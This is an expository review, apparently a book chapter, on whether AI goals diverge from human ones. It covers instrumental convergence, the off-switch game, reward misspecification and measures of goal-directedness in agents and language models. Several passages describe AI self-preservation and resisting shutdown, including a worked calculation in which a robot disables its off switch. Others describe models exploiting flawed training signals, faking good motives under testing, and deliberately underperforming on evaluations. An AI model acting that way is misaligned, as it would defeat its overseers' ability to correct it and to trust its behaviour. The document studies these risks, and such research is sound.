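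Even if the thesis is true, it only establishes which goals are possible, and we can't use it to predict which goals a machine will have. Developers do not choose goals at random. They train language models on human writing and then on human preferences. The thesis also allows for a superintelligent machine devoted to human welfare. But it rules out the idea that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would, for that reason, be too wise to do any harm.

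### Shared instrumental goals

A paperclip machine sounds harmless as long as it stays in its factory. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that harmless goals do not make a machine harmless, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives". By this he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", not urges. Bostrom turned the idea into a general claim, the instrumental convergence thesis:

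1. An agent has a final goal and chooses its actions by how much they advance it.
2. Some conditions make almost any final goal easier to reach. The agent usually does better if it keeps operating, if its future self still has the same goal, if it becomes more capable and if it has more resources.
3. A sufficiently intelligent agent will recognise this.
4. Therefore intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same instrumental ones.

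The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up the case of self-preservation by remarking that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, still makes a similar argument. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his warning that even without a bad actor, AI systems may derive subgoals that lead them to want to get rid of people.

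The premises show only that an agent has some reason to seek resources, not that this reason outweighs all others. Nearly everyone has a reason to want more money, since money helps with nearly everything, but most people don't rob banks. A coffee robot has a reason to stay switched on until the coffee arrives, but building a military bunker would take more time than it could save. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for existential catastrophe needs a strong version of the thesis, which neither the leading informal defence nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish.

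In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to look for the tendencies in agents whose final desires were picked at random. For example, an agent may open one of two doors and take one prize, with one prize behind the left door and two behind the right. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent will go right with a probability of two thirds, because that door leaves it more options. This is a bias, but a third of such agents still go left. Gallow found biases towards keeping more choices open, leaving less to chance and preserving one's present desires. He did not find them for the rest of Bostrom's list, which includes acquiring resources, and he concluded that the biases only weakly support predictions of catastrophe.

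*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that an argument about shutdown does not need to assume random goals. It starts from premises about an agent's need to persist and derives from them that a human power to override the agent is a disadvantage to it, whatever the agent's goal. The paper therefore does not have to justify the assumption, in the example of the two doors, that each prize is equally likely to be the favourite. But it concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

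A further difficulty is that there may be no fact about which option gives an agent more power. A builder would get more use from a forklift truck, for example, and a historian from a library card. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but argues that it may predict little, because we can't always rank options by power without knowing what the agent ultimately wants. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. The claim may therefore predict more about a machine that could gain such power than about one with modest options.

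### Whether an intelligent machine would revise its goal

Omohundro expected almost all systems to protect their goals from change. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) explains why in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Suppose something prompts a paperclip machine to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It has not yet changed its goal, so it still judges what is better by the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would almost certainly mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. By contrast, a machine that could give up its goals, as people sometimes do, might drop the paperclips once it understood how silly they were.

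A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would adopt a different goal if doing so produced more paperclips. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine threatens to smash it and destroy every paperclip in reach unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers to maintain a mountain-sized heap of paperclips if it does. The paperclip machine changes its goal because that results in more paperclips. *AGI Safety Literature Review* gives the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts. In both cases, the machine uses its old goal to decide whether to adopt the new one.

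The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that people who warn of catastrophe use "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that a superintelligent machine would escape human control refers to general intelligence that exceeds human ability in virtually every domain. The claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence refers to instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. Müller and Cannon argue that ethics is one of the domains in which people reason, so a machine with superhuman general intelligence should reason about ethics better than we do and notice that killing everybody to make paperclips is wrong.

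Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. People who fear such machines say it can work out that it will not win if somebody turns it off, and even that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also work out that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, other things being equal. They find it arbitrary to assume that the machine can reach the first two conclusions but not the third.

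Häggström replies that the machine can consider all of these thoughts without accepting them. More intelligence should make it harder to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then the claim that keeping a promise is better, other things being equal, is false, and a clever machine will see that. If "better" means something else, such as "causes less suffering", the machine can agree with the claim and keep playing Go.

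He admits that this reply would fail if three further claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and that knowing them would compel it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Even if all three are true, people might not like the result. Bostrom once considered the possibility that morality requires maximizing pleasure, in which case a superintelligence that acted morally would replace us with matter that produces pleasure more efficiently.

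Häggström seems right that intelligence alone does not guarantee good behaviour. But he assumes in his reply that the machine judges everything by a single fixed standard, and he concedes that relying on this assumption is somewhat circular. A language model that learned the word "better" from millions of human arguments may not use it in a single sense.

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues against the assumption of a fixed standard. He calls the reasoning about the paperclip machine the "finality argument", and thinks that it wrongly separates what an agent wants from what it believes. The two are connected partly because an agent has to interpret its goal. In an example he takes from the philosopher Steve Petersen, a machine has used up all the paper in the world and all the people who might clip it, so the next bent wire it makes may no longer count as a paperclip. If the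 machine decides that it doesn't, it has a reason to stop well before that point. More exact wording would not settle the matter for good, because technical terms depend on scientific theories, which can turn out to be wrong. For example, we would hardly know how to follow an eighteenth-century instruction to collect as much phlogiston as possible.

The other connection concerns whether a goal is worth pursuing. Totschnig argues that an agent with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it, so it would not pursue just any goal it was given. He says people also change their goals for this reason, and not only because evolution left them with muddled minds.

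The argument about meaning is the more convincing of the two. The usual defence is that the goal stays the same in name, but the owner still has no idea what the machine will take the name to mean. The argument about authority does not show that a machine would care if it understood that nothing justified its goal. People who learn that they like sweet food because their ancestors needed the calories go on liking it. Similarly, the machine might have no other standard by which to give up its goal.

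Totschnig thinks that both the fear of a paperclip machine and the hope of a superhuman servant that stays loyal forever are unfounded. If he is right, a machine's goals could drift from ours even if we had stated our goals correctly at the start.

### King Midas and the delivery robot

Goals are hard to state correctly. In the Greek myth, King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he got exactly that. His food and drink turned to gold, and in some versions so did his daughter. Russell calls the risk of giving a machine a badly chosen objective the King Midas problem. In *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, an excerpt from a book by the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh, Walsh and Osborne (2026) apply the name to a poorly thought-out prompt that leads an advanced AI to do something disastrous.

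A small example with numbers shows how the problem arises. Suppose a delivery robot can travel at any speed s up to 30. In an hour it delivers s parcels and breaks a further s²/60, because breakages rise faster than speed. Each delivery is worth 1 to the owner, and each breakage costs her 3. The robot's hourly value to her is therefore

s − 3(s²/60) = s − s²/20

The robot's value to its owner is highest at a speed of 10, where it delivers 10 parcels and is worth 5. At 20 it is worth nothing. If the manufacturer scored the robot only on the number of parcels it delivered, the robot would choose its top speed of 30, because breakages would not affect its score. It would deliver 30 parcels, break 15 and be worth −15 to its owner.

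If the robot's top speed had been 10, the fault in the score would not have shown, because going as fast as it could would have earned the highest score and also been best for the owner. She might have run it for years, concluded that the score was right, and then bought a faster motor, which would have exposed the fault. This is a good reason to worry about more capable machines in particular, since a better optimiser can make a harmless error in an objective harmful.

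Fixing the score is also harder than it looks. If the manufacturer noticed the breakages and took off 1 point for each, the score would become s − s²/60, which is still highest at 30, so the robot's speed would not change. A penalty of 2 would lower its speed to 15 and raise its value to 3.75. Only a penalty of 3 gives the owner what she wants, and that score still leaves out pedestrians. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports Russell's more general claim that nobody can include every goal, exception and caveat in a reward function and weight each one correctly.

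Russell points out in *If We Succeed* (2022) that a highly competent machine and people who cannot fully state their preferences are enough to cause these problems. He says this is why people's third wish to a genie is always to undo the first two. The machine does not have to become conscious or develop objectives of its own.

The story of the genie who grants wishes too literally fits language models less well. A model trained on many descriptions of deliveries will probably infer that a request to deliver "as many parcels as you can" does not permit it to break vases along the way. In such systems, much of the danger lies in the training signal rather than the user's request. For example, if graders reward flattery, the model learns to flatter. Experiments have shown trained systems exploiting faults in that signal.

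### The analogy with evolution

Even if the manufacturer found the right score and trained the robot on it, the robot might end up pursuing something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), partly by comparing training with evolution.

Over a very long time, natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who were most successful at passing on their genes. Yet it produced people who want sugar, sex, company and the admiration of their neighbours, rather than people who aim to pass on as many genes as possible. In the past, getting these things tended to go with having surviving descendants. People have since invented contraception and sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Few men are eager to donate to sperm banks, even though doing so could give them many more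 biological children.

In the analogy, training corresponds to natural selection, and the training signal to reproductive success. A machine might acquire many odd preferences that happen to go with high scores in training. Just as people satisfy a taste for sweetness with sucralose, it might later satisfy those preferences in ways its makers never wanted, especially if it became powerful enough to rearrange its surroundings. This could happen even if nobody made a mistake in the score.

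Evolution shows that a long and powerful process of selection can produce minds that want something other than what it selected for. But it is only one case, and training differs from it in important ways. Our ancestors had no concept of a gene, so selection could hardly have given them a desire to spread genes. A language model already has a detailed concept of what people want, because it has read so much about it. Developers can also inspect a model, test it in unusual situations and train it again if they dislike what they find, whereas natural selection works without foresight. However, a capable model may realise that developers are testing it and behave well in order to pass, which no organism did under natural selection.

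In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) accepts that machines may end up with strange, inhuman motives, and asks how much that matters. He agrees that alien values would be a serious problem in a machine built to reshape the long-term future according to its own values, as would human values with small flaws. But he thinks the aim should be to build machines that follow instructions safely. For that, the most important motives are those that lead a machine to reject what he calls rogue options, such as escaping human control, and these motives apply to its actions rather than to the long-term state of the world.

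Suppose the delivery robot never goes faster than 10 because it is attached to the hum its motor makes at that speed. This motive is not human and has nothing to do with the owner's vases, but the vases survive. Carlsmith makes a similar point about image classifiers. They sort pictures in somewhat inhuman ways, and changes too small for a person to notice can fool them, but they can still be reliable enough for practical use.

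Carlsmith acknowledges that this reply has weaknesses. A machine that also has long-term aims may look for the nearest option its scruples allow. For example, the robot that will not exceed a speed of 10 might start throwing parcels over hedges. Alien motives also make it harder for people to predict what a machine will do in a new situation, and a machine may fake good motives during training. Carlsmith is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human machines with strange drives to turn down opportunities for power.

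Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about where errors do damage. If a machine pursues an outcome as hard as it can, a small error in the goal may ruin everything. If it mainly refuses to do certain things, it can have many errors elsewhere as long as the refusals hold in the situations it meets. Whether they will hold is an empirical question that can't be settled by analogy with evolution.

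### A robot with a reason to leave its off switch alone

People could tolerate many wrong goals in a machine if they could always stop it. The instrumental convergence thesis suggests that a machine will resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve its goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which a machine would prefer to leave its off switch enabled.

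The off-switch game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it does not know exactly what that is. When considering an action, it can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait, leaving the human free to switch it off. In the version in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the value of the action is first drawn at random, and only the human learns the result.

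Suppose the delivery robot is deciding whether to take a short cut across its owner's lawn. It estimates an 80% chance that she wouldn't mind, in which case the short cut is worth +10 to her, and a 20% chance that she has just sown grass, in which case it is worth −20.

If it acts at once, the average result is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it waits, she lets it go ahead when the short cut is worth +10 and stops it when the short cut is worth −20, so the average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Waiting beats acting at once by 4, which is the average damage the switch prevents.

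The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let U be the value of the action to the human. Acting at once yields the average of U, and switching off yields 0. Waiting yields the average of whichever is larger, U or 0, because the human stops the robot whenever U is negative. The larger of the two is never less than either, so waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the human's decision gives the robot information about what she wants.

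This result assumes that the human is rational, in the sense that she always makes the decision that is better for her. Suppose instead that the owner makes the right decision with probability q, whether the short cut is good or bad. Waiting now yields

0.8 × q × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − q) × 20 = 12q − 4

Waiting yields more than 4 only if q, the probability that she is right, is above two thirds. If she is right 60 per cent of the time, waiting yields 3.2, so a robot whose goal is to do what is best for her should disable the switch and cross the lawn.

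A robot with no doubts is even less tolerant of her mistakes. If it is certain that the short cut is worth 10, waiting for her yields 10q, so even the slightest chance that she will make a mistake gives it a reason to bypass her. Sometimes people would want that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the child an off switch. But it would be alarming if the car mistook an adult for a toddler and ignored the adult's attempt to switch it off.

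The robot also becomes less willing to wait as it learns more about its owner, because the more confident it is about her wishes, the less it gains from letting her decide. A designer could keep the robot artificially unsure, but this would make it less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. They also assumed that the robot can learn about her wishes only from what she does with the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, use that source to learn her wishes, and then decide for itself.

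Most importantly, the game assumes that the robot already wants whatever is best for the human. A robot that wanted only to deliver parcels would have no reason to let a human switch it off, since that would leave parcels undelivered. The game shows that the right sort of uncertainty can make a well-meaning machine correctable, but it doesn't show how to build a machine that means well.

### Why Russell thinks a full match is unattainable

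Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, has built his research programme around this kind of uncertainty. In the usual practice in AI, which he calls the "standard model", people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. He considers this a mistake for machines that act in the real world. In his alternative, the objectives remain in people, and machines try to satisfy them while treating them as only partly known. The machines learn about these objectives from what people do, including what they choose, ask for, forbid and leave alone.

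Russell acknowledges that this learning would be difficult. When a chess player makes a losing move, a machine that assumed she was perfectly rational would infer that she wanted to lose. People's preferences also change with experience, so a machine would have to decide whether to serve the preferences someone has in 2022 or those they will have in 2035. Worse, it might nudge people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Different people also want different things, and he considers how a machine should weigh their preferences an unsolved problem in economics and moral philosophy.

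He went further in October 2026, in an interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, where he commented on OpenAI's decision to withhold a model after worrying test results. According to a Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he called it unattainable to build machines that match people perfectly and know exactly what we want. He said he regretted introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014, and criticised the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself. He said the standard model worked in the laboratory because a robot that could only travel to the lift had few ways to behave unexpectedly.

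A full match between machine and human goals looks unattainable, if only because there is no finished list of human goals to match. But no two people's goals match fully either, and many people live together without disaster, partly because neither person can do very much harm before the other objects. So Russell's conclusion is more a reason to care about correction than a reason for despair. Russell and Carlsmith both want machines that accept limits without sharing every human goal. Russell hopes to achieve this by making machines uncertain about what people want, and Carlsmith by giving them motives that make certain actions unacceptable to them.

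### Four separate problems

Divergence creates several problems, and solving one does not necessarily solve the others. One problem is stating the goal. The delivery robot's manufacturer had to think of breakages and then give them the right weight. This problem exists even for a machine that learns nothing and does exactly what its program specifies.

A machine can learn the wrong goal even when it is rewarded for the right one. The tidying robot earned points for putting toys in the box, but it learned to take them to the door.

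A third problem is keeping the machine correctable after people have made one of these mistakes. The delivery robot's owner must be able to stop it, change its score and send it out again, without the robot treating any of this as an obstacle to its deliveries. Errors in the goal are mostly a nuisance if the machine is correctable, but otherwise the first version of the goal has to be good enough for as long as the machine runs.

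Finally, an off switch is of little use unless the machine's owner notices that its goal is wrong. A robot with a top speed of 10 behaves perfectly whether or not its goal takes breakages into account, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the error. A machine with a motive for hiding its goal could be much harder to assess.

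## Measuring a machine's goals from its behaviour and from its internal states

While its motor limits it to a speed of 10, the delivery robot drives exactly the same way whether its goal is to deliver parcels or to deliver them without breaking them. Its owner could watch it for years without learning which goal it has. Anyone who tries to infer a machine's goals from its behaviour faces this ambiguity, so some researchers have begun to look for goals inside the machine instead.

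### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. It is used to find a reward that would explain a given behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the basic difficulty that more than one reward always fits. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no action would be a mistake.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, and some of it goes away with more observation. Doubling every reward changes nothing about what an agent prefers. The robot's owner can fit a faster motor and see whether the vases survive. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found an ambiguity that no amount of observation removes. It arises when the observer does not know how rational the agent is. Suppose a woman in a café orders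 tea when she could have had coffee. Here are two explanations:

- She prefers tea, and she picks what she likes best.
- She prefers coffee, and she picks what she likes least.

A café customer's next order won't settle what she prefers. If the café adds hot chocolate to the menu and she orders it, she may like it best, she may like it least and be choosing against her preferences, or she may have no preferences and order from habit. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any set of preferences fits any behaviour if the observer can freely choose how the agent turns preferences into actions.

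Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably pick out the first one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest program that describes both the preferences and the way of acting on them. Reversing both takes little more than two minus signs, so the perverse explanation is about as short as the sensible one. Some absurd explanations are shorter still. One of them gives the woman a reward for doing whatever she does, which adds almost nothing to a bare record of her behaviour. A realistic account of a person, with her tastes and weaknesses, would be a good deal longer. The proof has a loophole, since someone could invent a programming language in which the right answer is the shortest program, but nobody would have a reason to choose that language without already knowing the answer.

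People constantly infer each other's preferences and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as rational, and that they use these assumptions to interpret behaviour rather than deriving them from it. We have decent grounds for making such assumptions about other humans, who are built much as we are. Our grounds are weaker for a neural network, although we know what training signal it received and rarely know anything so definite about a person.

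The observer in the proof can predict what the agent would do in every situation but still can't tell what it wants, because a mistake can look the same as a different goal. When the tidying robot stacks toys by the door, it may be succeeding at taking them to the door or failing to take them to the box, and its movements are the same in both cases. Researchers who measure goals have to assume something that rules out one of these descriptions, usually that the agent is at least roughly good at getting what it wants.

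### Telling agents from devices

It is easier to ask whether any goal explains a system's behaviour better than no goal does. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned Dennett's intentional stance into a way to calculate this. They moved a triangle around a small maze containing four coloured balloons, then compared explanations of its path that assumed a goal with explanations that did not.

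In the first sort of explanation, the triangle is a device that reacts only to what is directly in front of it and to its own last move. Rules such as "when you meet a wall, turn right" are enough to describe it, and more than 100 trillion sets of such rules are possible. In the second sort, the triangle is an agent that has chosen a balloon and takes a shortest route to it, with occasional wrong turns. Orseau and colleagues started with even odds on the two sorts, then adjusted them according to how probable each made the observed path.

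When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was more than 900 times as probable as the device explanation. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was hundreds of millions of times as probable as the agent one. In another trial, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. The agent explanation was still much more probable, because simple reactions would hardly ever have brought the triangle to such an awkward spot. Neither explanation fitted a path of 100 random moves well, and the calculation gave a 92 per cent probability that it came from a device.

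In the most instructive trial, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned back for another. When the calculation required an agent to stick to one goal, the device explanation did much better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent explanation did better by an enormous margin for the same path. The calculation classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, although they admit that one might be tempted to say it wanted to avoid walls. Avoiding walls was not one of the four goals on their list, so the calculation could not attribute that goal to the triangle.

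This is a reasonable way to compare explanations people have already thought of. But it can't reveal goals nobody listed, and unexpected goals are the ones that worry people most in machines.

### How goal-directed is a mouse?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of the degree to which a system pursues a goal, which can also be used to search for the system's goals. It is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, where entropy is a measure of randomness. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by supposing that the system has a certain goal than by guessing at random.

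In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it moves left or right.

The observer begins by drawing a causal model in which the position of the cheese affects which way the mouse goes, and the two together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. The observer then marks the mouse's movement as the decision and getting the cheese as the possible goal, with a utility of 1 for success and −1 for failure. The model has to be causal because pursuing a goal means having an effect on something. If nothing the mouse does could affect whether it gets the cheese, its score is 0 however it moves.

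MacDermott and colleagues next predict what a mouse with this goal would do. Mice may be better or worse at getting cheese, so the researchers make a separate prediction for every possible rate of success. For each rate they choose the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. For example, they predict that a mouse with an overall success rate of 80 per cent will reach the cheese 80 per cent of the time on each side. A mouse that always succeeded on the left and succeeded 60 per cent of the time on the right would have the same overall rate, but a liking for cheese does not explain why the left should be easier.

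All these predictions have the same form. The probability of a move is proportional to

e^(β × expected utility of the move)

where β stands for how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. If β is 0, it moves at random. If β is 0.69, the two moves get weights of 2 and 0.5, so the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 2/2.5, or 80 per cent. If β is negative, it tends to go the wrong way.

Finally, the observer picks the value of β that best predicts the real mouse, takes the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, and subtracts the same figure for a coin toss. For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, this is

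0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

The same calculation for other mice gives these scores:

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| 60% of the time | 0.02 |
| 50% of the time (random) | 0 |
| 20% of the time | 0.19 |
| Never | 0.69 |

The top score of 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, because each move by a perfectly reliable mouse doubles the odds that it is pursuing the goal rather than moving at random. Scores add across moves, so a mouse that made ten such choices correctly would score 6.9.

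A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, which looks odd. MacDermott and colleagues argue that the score measures how unlikely the outcome is to be an accident, and that a mouse that misses the cheese every time is plainly responding to it. They note that anyone who dislikes the equal scores can give a minus sign to mice that do worse than chance. Either way, the size of the score measures only how strongly the cheese governs the mouse's behaviour, so someone assessing a medical robot would also want to know the sign.

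If the observer doesn't know the goal, a computer can search a large class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent had to reach a far corner without being blown over a cliff. As expected, the agent's score fell when they made its behaviour more random. They then kept its behaviour optimal and widened the target from one square to as many as four. The score for the true goal fell, because reaching an easy target is weak evidence of trying. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent went to the nearest target squares, so its behaviour strongly suggested the narrower goal of reaching those squares in particular, and the search found that goal instead of the true one.

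The measure also has trouble separating final goals from instrumental ones. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect an outcome only through an earlier one, it will score at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. If a student's evening job could affect her chances of attending medical school only through her bank balance, she would score at least as high for her balance as for medical school. This is useful because an observer can find evidence of long-term aims in short-term behaviour, but it doesn't help the observer decide whether a machine that acquires money or computing power wants it for its own sake.

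MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A system may score near zero if the observer doesn't test for the goal it is pursuing. Any system with fixed behaviour gets a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so measuring how strongly a language model aims at its own text would be pointless. Computing the score requires running other behaviours in the same environment, which may be impractical for anything large. The score also applies only to the situations in which the system was observed. In the simulated rooms where the toy box always stood next to the door, the tidying robot would get the same score for aiming at the box as for aiming at the door.

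### Ability and effort

The mouse that reaches the cheese 60 per cent of the time scores only 0.02. It may have little interest in cheese, or it may have a bad nose and be doing its best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by asking how fully a system uses the abilities it has. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

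If 60 per cent is the best the mouse's nose allows, the mouse scores (60 − 50)/(60 − 50), or 1. A mouse with a perfect nose and the same record would score 0.2.

Everitt and colleagues applied this to eight language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models stacked imaginary blocks by typing commands. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement had a random error of around 10 per cent, so it needed to average several measurements. To find out what each model was capable of, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to report the height of one block. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully when building them.

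Most of the models performed below their capability. Every one of them took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved the results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures a stable trait of a model. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so the ranking itself is mainly of historical interest.

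A low score is still ambiguous. Everitt and colleagues measure only how fully a model pursues the goal in its instructions, and they note that developers may also have trained it to give short answers and finish promptly. A model that measures each block only once may be putting little effort into the assigned goal, or it may be fully committed to both that goal and finishing quickly. The method also assumes that a model does its best on the small tasks. If a model deliberately did badly on them, the method would underestimate its ability and so overestimate its effort on the large tasks.

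### Whether goal-directedness is there to be measured

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* gives the most thorough critique of these measures. Its three main objections to studying behaviour also start with the example of the mouse.

One difficulty is deciding how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, or any cheese, or cheese today, or relief from hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour. Any description that fits the behaviour can be made more detailed and still fit, and the paper offers no general way to choose between them. This difficulty arose in the cliff experiment, where the search settled on a goal that was narrower than the right one.

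But an experimenter could answer many of the questions the paper uses to illustrate the difficulty, such as whether the mouse would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, or go for cheese in a different grid. Some distinctions will always remain untested, but the same is true of people. A man who asks for tea usually hasn't decided whether he would accept it in a bowl, and we don't conclude that whether he wants tea is a matter of opinion. How much detail is enough depends on what the observer needs to predict.

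Another objection is that a mouse in a grid with no cheese might be searching for cheese or just wandering about, and nobody could tell which from its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues would give any such mouse a score of 0. The paper argues that 0 is also the highest score available in that grid, so every behaviour there counts as equally goal-directed. This is correct, but it is a serious problem only if 0 means that the mouse has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and they say that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. Putting cheese in the grid would make it possible to look for evidence that the mouse is seeking it.

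The objection about several agents is harder to answer. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which depends in turn on what the other expects the first to do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing. Game theory has methods for such cases, but the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Companies now run AI agents in large teams, but the measures described so far all treat other agents as part of the environment. These difficulties limit what anybody can compute at present, but they don't show that a bluffing mouse has no goal, and calling its move a bluff already assumes that it has one.

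The paper correctly states that every one of these scores depends on the observer's choices, such as which goals to consider and what to count as a decision. But two observers who make the same choices will calculate the same number, and they can check whether the favoured goal predicts what the system does next. The paper does not describe the measures as fundamentally misguided, and recommends that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where they fit. Its preferred approach is to put agents into realistic simulations with other agents and watch how their behaviour develops. This seems a sensible addition, though observers will still have to decide which patterns of behaviour count as pursuing a goal.

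### Why a known goal may not be enough

Even an observer who knew exactly what a machine was trying to achieve might be unable to predict what it would do in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for agents that always choose what they believe to be best. An agent's actions depend on its beliefs as well as its goal, and different beliefs can produce the same behaviour until circumstances change.

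Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B, with the goal of making as many patients as possible healthy. It has learned from experience that A helps 60 per cent of patients and B helps 40 per cent, so it chooses A. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40 per cent of the earlier patients had naturally.

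Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs that the AI might hold about how blood pressure, treatment and recovery are connected. Both match every statistic from the earlier patients. Under the first set, fixing the blood pressure would raise A's success rate to 80 per cent and lower B's to 20 per cent, so the AI would choose A. Under the second, A's rate would fall to 40 per cent and B's would rise to 80 per cent, so it would choose B. Nobody could tell from the AI's record which it would choose.

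The mathematics also shows when prediction becomes possible. In this example, an observer can be certain that the AI will choose A for the new patients if, among the earlier patients,

(share who had the new blood pressure and recovered under A) + (share who had it and did not recover under B) > 1

Among patients who naturally had that blood pressure, A always worked and B worked half the time. These patients made up 40 per cent of the total, so the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the observer can't rule out either treatment. Had they made up 90 per cent, the sum would have been 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35, and the observer could have ruled out B. The more familiar the new situation is from training, the more past behaviour reveals about it. Watching the AI in several different environments also narrows the possibilities.

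If the AI learns that something about its patients has changed but nobody can specify how, no record of its behaviour, however long, lets observers rule out any decision it might make. Observers also can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its own decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient from another group would have fared equally well, because every record is compatible with that belief.

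All this assumes that the observer knows the goal. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned to pursue its own idea of health instead of the one its designers measure. If nobody knows how the two are related, the observer can predict nothing about new situations. If the two are known to agree closely, the observer can still make some predictions, but with wider margins. In the example, an observer who knew the goal could be sure that the AI would not rate A more than 40 percentage points below B. When the AI's idea of health is present in at least 90 per cent of the cases that the designers count as healthy, that limit rises to 64 points.

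These limits apply to any agent, human or machine, that acts on beliefs an observer cannot see. Bellot and colleagues see the limits as a reason to find out what an AI believes about the world, either by designing it so that its beliefs are known or by inferring them.

### Looking for goals inside a network

Researchers can read every number inside a neural network while it runs, which nobody can do with a brain, but it is hard to know what the numbers mean. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read particular information from the network's internal activity.

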